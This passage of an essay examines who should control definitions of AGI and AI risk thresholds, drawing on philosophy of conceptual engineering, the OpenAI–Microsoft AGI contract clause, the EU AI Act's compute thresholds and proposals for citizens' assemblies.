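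The dispute over GPT-6 Astra went differently. Brockman described AGI as fuzzy and almost spiritual, so nobody could use OpenAI's data to show that he was wrong, and he couldn't show that his critics were. But this difference came from how people used the concepts, not from the words themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues attached tests to "AGI" too, and anyone who doubts their score of 57 percent for GPT-5 can regrade it. ARC-AGI-3 also has published scoring rules, even if people disagree about which of Astra's two scores to use. The defense of thresholds therefore shows that a named test is better than none. It favors thresholds over a carefully defined AGI only because thresholds also come with a response, and critics can check whether the company carried it out.

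Being able to correct a threshold also makes it easier to weaken one, since both involve rewriting the policy. To help distinguish the two, a developer could publish its verdict on current models under both the old and new wording. If the verdicts match, the change probably only clarified the threshold. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company should have to explain why the old one was in the wrong place. Nobody could make this comparison for "AGI" in OpenAI's charter, because the company never said how it would apply the original definition.

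Corrections also have to arrive in time. On November 5, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models as of July 15, almost four months earlier, might have crossed the early warning threshold. If AI were advancing at twice its earlier pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

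## Who may decide what the word means?

Anthropic can rewrite the threshold at which it takes precautions, and OpenAI can call any of its models AGI. Even if their wording is good, that doesn't settle whether anyone else has to accept it. Philosophers discuss both an implementation problem, how to get people to use a concept, and an authority problem, why people should accept a concept that someone recommends. A company with a large audience can spread a concept that nobody has good reason to adopt, and people can ignore a useful concept that a careful researcher offers them.

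### Why precision isn't enough

In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) starts from the fact that people can understand a concept without living by it. An ethnographer may know what the Sabbath requires and still not observe it. Similarly, someone can learn how to score a model on the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI without treating a high score as a reason to do anything. To get people to act on the score, the definition's supporters have to explain why those people should care about it.

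Precision alone rarely gives people a reason to accept a new definition. The everyday concept of a person is vague, and some philosophers have tried to give it exact boundaries. Queloz asks what we should do if an exact version permitted infanticide in cases where the ordinary concept makes it abhorrent. He thinks people horrified by this have no reason to give way just because the new concept is tidier. He borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein, in which someone asks for a bread knife to cut bread and is given a razor blade because it is sharper.

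According to Queloz, a concept has authority for people if using it helps with something they already care about. Redefining a word doesn't change what they care about. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for example, defined liberty so that it could never conflict with equality. Bernard Williams objected that people value liberty because they don't want to be in someone else's power, and they will still feel this way after the word is redefined. Sometimes society can give people more liberty only by accepting less equality, and people who used Dworkin's concept would not see that choice.

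A company could do something similar by defining AGI as broadly capable AI that benefits humanity. "Dangerous AGI" would then be a contradiction in terms. People who fear powerful AI would have as much reason to fear it as before, but they would need another word for the AI they fear.

Queloz accepts that precision can give a concept authority where people already want precision, as logicians do. Lawyers drafting a contract and developers deciding when to add safeguards similarly have good reason to want an exact definition of AGI or an exact threshold. Someone who worries about losing control of AI has reason to adopt the same definition only if it tracks that danger.

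This test works well for rejecting a definition that serves nobody's purposes, but less well when purposes conflict. An investor may want "AGI" to mark the point when AI can replace most workers, while a safety researcher wants it to mark a point well before AI can escape control. Each definition would have authority for the person who wanted it. If a single definition has to bind both, someone must make a political decision about whose purpose comes first.

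### Control over concepts

Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that a free society should be glad of the implementation problem, which philosophers often treat as an unfortunate obstacle. They think a society could overcome the problem if it wanted to, because some professions already have. The World Health Organization regularly revises its international classification of diseases, and doctors, insurers, drug companies and regulators can then adopt the changes together. Medical schools and licensing rules help ensure that two doctors mean the same thing by a medical term.

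Queloz and Bieber don't want anyone to have this kind of control over the concepts of a whole society. One reason is that people could abuse it. Even if the first people to hold it used it well, their successors might not. Queloz and Bieber take this argument from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought that liberals should above all protect the weak from the powerful. The argument applies to powerful companies as well as governments.

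People can control a concept without issuing a definition. Queloz and Bieber cite Victor Klemperer's account of language in Nazi Germany, where for 12 years people increasingly heard "heroism" used only for military bravery. Young people who wanted to unlearn Nazi ideas after the war still used the word that way without realizing it. Advertisers also change how people think without issuing definitions, though they have far less power and usually more ordinary aims.

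Their other reason concerns democracy. They imagine a country with open elections and majority votes, where a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering can get everyone to adopt the concepts it chooses. The ministry could design a concept of legitimate government that the current government was certain to satisfy. Citizens would then approve of their rulers. But because the rulers would have produced that approval, it could no longer limit their power.

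Queloz and Bieber present this as a reason for caution that other considerations may outweigh, and they accept that control comes in degrees. They also allow professions to centralize control if the body in charge has power only within a limited domain, announces its changes openly, and is accountable to the people affected, for example because they can vote its leaders out.

Queloz and Bieber's argument overstates the danger if it is meant to cover every way of making conceptual change easier, because change doesn't require central enforcement. People often adopt a usage because those they trust have adopted it and seem to have good reasons. Most people who stopped calling whales fish, for example, never studied zoology. Someone with a better term for dangerous AI could first persuade the researchers who test models, then show journalists that these researchers use the term and explain why.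 Nobody would have to comply. This could still go wrong if the reformer lied about how many experts agreed, but honest persuasion is much less risky than enforcement by a ministry. The political danger depends mainly on the method, so Queloz and Bieber have a strong case against enforcement but a weak one against persuasion.

AI risk terms fall on both sides of their line. Terms such as "critical capability level" resemble the names of diseases, because mostly specialists use them and confusion could do harm. If one developer reports that its model is "High" for cyberattacks and another reports that its model is below the "critical" level, a regulator needs to know which model is more dangerous. A technical body could give these terms common meanings without telling anyone else how to talk.

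The definition of "AGI" is harder to leave to specialists. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued, any definition involves judgments about which work and which human abilities matter. Citizens also use the word when they argue about whether companies should build such systems at all. An official who could impose one meaning on everyone would have an unfair influence on that argument.

The comparison with medicine also has limits. The World Health Organization classifies diseases but doesn't sell the drugs for them, whereas AI developers write thresholds, test their own models against them and sell the models. A threshold is supposed to limit what a company does, but a company that controls the wording can write a limit that it will always satisfy. This is a small version of the problem with the ministry's concept of legitimacy. Technical terms also reach people who aren't specialists. When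 a company reports that a model is below the critical level, legislators may take this to mean that the model is safe.

### Why people resist

Gibbons points out in *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* that a proposed concept can fail even if everyone understands it, because some people gain by blocking it. Mississippi passed a law that stopped makers of plant-based food from calling their products "veggie burgers" or "vegan hot dogs". Supporters said the law would prevent confusion among shoppers, but plant-based food companies said its real aim was to protect livestock farmers from competition. Americans had a similar dispute over whether oat and almond drinks could be called "milk". Better definitions wouldn't have ended either dispute, because each side had sales at stake.

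People can also gain from arguing over a word, whatever it ends up meaning. Someone may win status within a political party by attacking the other side's use of a word. A critic of AI companies and an executive who announces AGI could both attract attention this way, and neither would benefit from settling the definition.

Small groups agree on terms more easily when they share an aim. Gibbons cites experiments in which pairs of people navigating a maze together quickly settled on common terms. They had the same goal, and neither could gain by refusing to cooperate. Evaluators at two safety institutes who want to compare results are in a similar position, but two companies competing for customers are not.

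People may not adopt a revised concept even when nobody opposes it. In *Conceptual Revision in Action* (2025), Landes and Reuter tried to bring online participants' concepts of "planet" and "dinosaur" into line with those of experts. They later retested the participants without telling them the test was connected to the lesson, so people couldn't just repeat what they thought the researchers wanted. The revision worked for "planet" but not for "dinosaur". "AGI" is probably harder to change than either, because both of those words have recognized experts and little money depends on their definitions.

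Meanings can also drift without anyone trying to change them. In 2025, Fortune described OpenAI's public definition of AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks as well as a human or better. That is a lower standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, because it leaves out physical work and lets a system qualify by equaling people instead of outperforming them.

### The contract that depended on AGI

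OpenAI and Microsoft had opposing interests but relied on the same vague term, AGI, in their agreements. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* follows these agreements from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

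Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had been achieved. Fortune reported that people saw this power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft was said to worry about a premature announcement. The worry was reasonable even if OpenAI was honest, because when a definition leaves room for judgment, people tend to find the reading that benefits them more convincing.

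In 2023, the companies agreed on a more concrete test, according to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the more familiar requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

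The profit test protected Microsoft, since OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. In Queloz's terms, the test may have had authority for the investors, who cared about their returns, but it had none for anyone worried about safety, because a dangerous system might never earn $100 billion. It was also less exact than it looks, because the reported wording concerned the ability to generate profits, which the companies could still have disputed, and not profits already earned, which accountants can count.

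In October 2025, the companies agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) didn't say in its announcement who would choose the experts or what standard they would apply. The companies also made less depend on the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. But AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. A verified declaration would also end the revenue share, and Microsoft would lose its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep through 2030. OpenAI therefore still had reasons to want an early declaration, and Microsoft had reasons to want a late one.

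Under one provision, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, the models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies could check these limits without agreeing on what intelligence is.

| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No contractual test made public | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
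| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | No test in the announcement | OpenAI, with verification by a panel | Azure exclusivity, the revenue share and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | None in the announced terms | Nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

On April 27, 2026, the companies announced another amendment. Microsoft kept its license through 2032, the date set the previous October, but lost exclusivity. OpenAI's payments became "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and got a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge concluded from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause was dead, and Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer had a contractual trigger supports them. Aguilera Briones is more cautious about the April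 documents, which don't reveal why the companies made the change or whether the panel kept any role.

Gibbons recommends dealing with this kind of conflict by changing what people stand to gain or lose from it, and the two companies did so. They never published an agreed definition of AGI, but they no longer needed one once no money depended on the word.

Safety commitments can't use this solution, because a threshold protects people only if something depends on it. But regulators could change companies' incentives for interpreting it. Suppose that admitting a model has crossed a threshold would cost a company $200 million in delays, and that outsiders would catch it hiding this 25 percent of the time. The penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $800 million before honesty was cheaper on average. If better audits raised the chance of detection to 80 percent, a penalty of just over $250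 million would be enough. The threshold's wording wouldn't change, but the company would have less reason to interpret it in its own favor.

### An audit of who controls the definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes asking five questions about any definition of AGI: who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify the result or appeal against it, and who may change the definition and under what rules. The answers don't produce a score. If a company has a financial interest in a definition, people have reason to want someone else to check it, but that interest doesn't make the definition wrong, just as a safety standard written by a manufacturer could be sound.

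| Definition | Who wrote it | Who controls its use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | The company | The company, with no public procedure for changing it |
| Levels of AGI | Researchers at Google DeepMind | The choice of tests and later revisions remain tied to Google DeepMind |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | AI researchers, using an older theory of human abilities | No fixed rules for adapting the tests, weighting the abilities or certifying a result |
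| ARC-AGI | Its designers, within a nonprofit prize program | The designers, with public versions and disclosed prizes |

The last two definitions tie for the best marks on Aguilera Briones's technical criteria, which include breadth and testability. Yet people outside the projects have little formal say over either definition, so a test can be well designed without being run accountably.

The audit also considers countries that had no part in writing any of these definitions. A government that adopts a foreign company's definition of "general" or "frontier" AI in its own rules may also have to accept the company's later changes to it. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their clause when it stopped suiting them, but such a government has no say in the changes. Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about Latin America. The 19 countries in a regional AI index produce about 6.6 percent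 of the world's output but receive about 1.12 percent of global investment in AI.

Aguilera Briones calls the missing capacity "definitional sovereignty", meaning that a country's institutions can challenge an imported definition, decide whether a system meets it, and refuse changes that don't suit the public. A country can have this capacity without writing its own definitions. Shared definitions make test results easier to compare and spare small countries a lot of work. Handing the definition to a ministry or a favored local company that answered to nobody wouldn't help much either, since this would only change who had captured it. Aguilera Briones acknowledges a professional interest in governments adopting the idea.

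### Who has the best claim?

Developers have a good claim to decide what their own staff should test for, because they know their models best and can change a threshold within weeks when it turns out to measure the wrong thing. But they have a poor claim to decide how much danger everyone else should accept, because they profit from releasing the model while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. A published threshold meets the openness condition, one of Queloz and Bieber's three, but it is harder to see how the public could hold a company to account when it can both apply the threshold and rewrite it.

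Independent scientists are better placed to judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to. They can show, for instance, that success at short coding tasks is weak evidence of an ability to manage a year-long project. But expertise in measurement can't settle what probability of a catastrophe is acceptable, and many independent scientists depend on companies for funding or access to models.

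Standards bodies can bring companies, scientists and governments together and give a term one meaning across an industry. The best-known example from a neighboring field is SAE, the engineering association whose levels describe how much of the driving a car can do itself. Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI on these levels. SAE presented them as a way to simplify and clarify communication, but critics quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that they also promoted a single vision of the future of transport, led by experts and centered on automated vehicles. A scale with full automation at the top makes everything below it look unfinished, even though a city might do better with more buses. A scale that ends in superhuman AI could make less capable AI look unfinished too, so a standards body should keep its scale of danger separate from any scale of progress.

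Legislators can impose duties on unwilling companies, and voters can remove legislators. Legislators also need terms that a court can apply, which may be why the main legal duties don't depend on the term "AGI". The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition keeps AGI's idea of breadth but omits the comparison with humans, so nobody has to decide whether a model is as intelligent as a person.

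Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties, including safety testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number for a language model as

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, that it learns from. A model with 100 billion such values that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is above it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its line ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

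Counting calculations is far more exact than judging whether something is AGI, and a developer can estimate the count before training begins. But the count is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can make a smaller model as capable as an older one above the threshold. The EU's lawmakers allowed for this. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold, a provider can argue that its model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This arrangement comes closer to Queloz and Bieber's conditions than a company's own policy does, because it covers a limited domain, its rules are public, and elected politicians can block a change.

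The public has the strongest claim to decide what risks it should bear and what kinds of AI are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that most definitions of AGI come from people with power over the technology, while the people it is likely to harm have little say. They don't think publishing the reasons for a definition is enough to fix this. They draw on a study of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 89 percent of government reviews of a summary for policymakers came from developed countries. Even with information about the panel's choices, people without specialist knowledge often couldn't work out an alternative that better fitted their values.

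Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest participatory methods for choosing definitions, such as citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue and tries to influence politicians and public opinion. Specialists would still take part, since laypeople can't be expected to design a test of hacking ability on their own.

An assembly would be well suited to deciding whether a small chance of a mass-casualty attack is worth accepting for faster medical research, or whether losing most office jobs should count as a danger that triggers a response. It would be poorly suited to choosing between a 50 percent and an 80 percent time horizon, or to responding when a new model makes last month's test useless. Specialists could make those choices within limits that legislators set after hearing from the public.

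Values and measurement aren't completely separate, however. Queloz and Bieber note that people who agree on a goal can still reasonably disagree about which concept will serve it. Suppose an assembly asks for an early warning of dangerous AI. Evaluators must choose between a test that gives many false alarms and one that sometimes misses a dangerous model. This choice involves values as well as technical judgment, because it determines whether mistakes will harm developers or the public. The evaluators should therefore report how often they expect each kind of error, in terms the assembly can understand, before anyone adopts the test.
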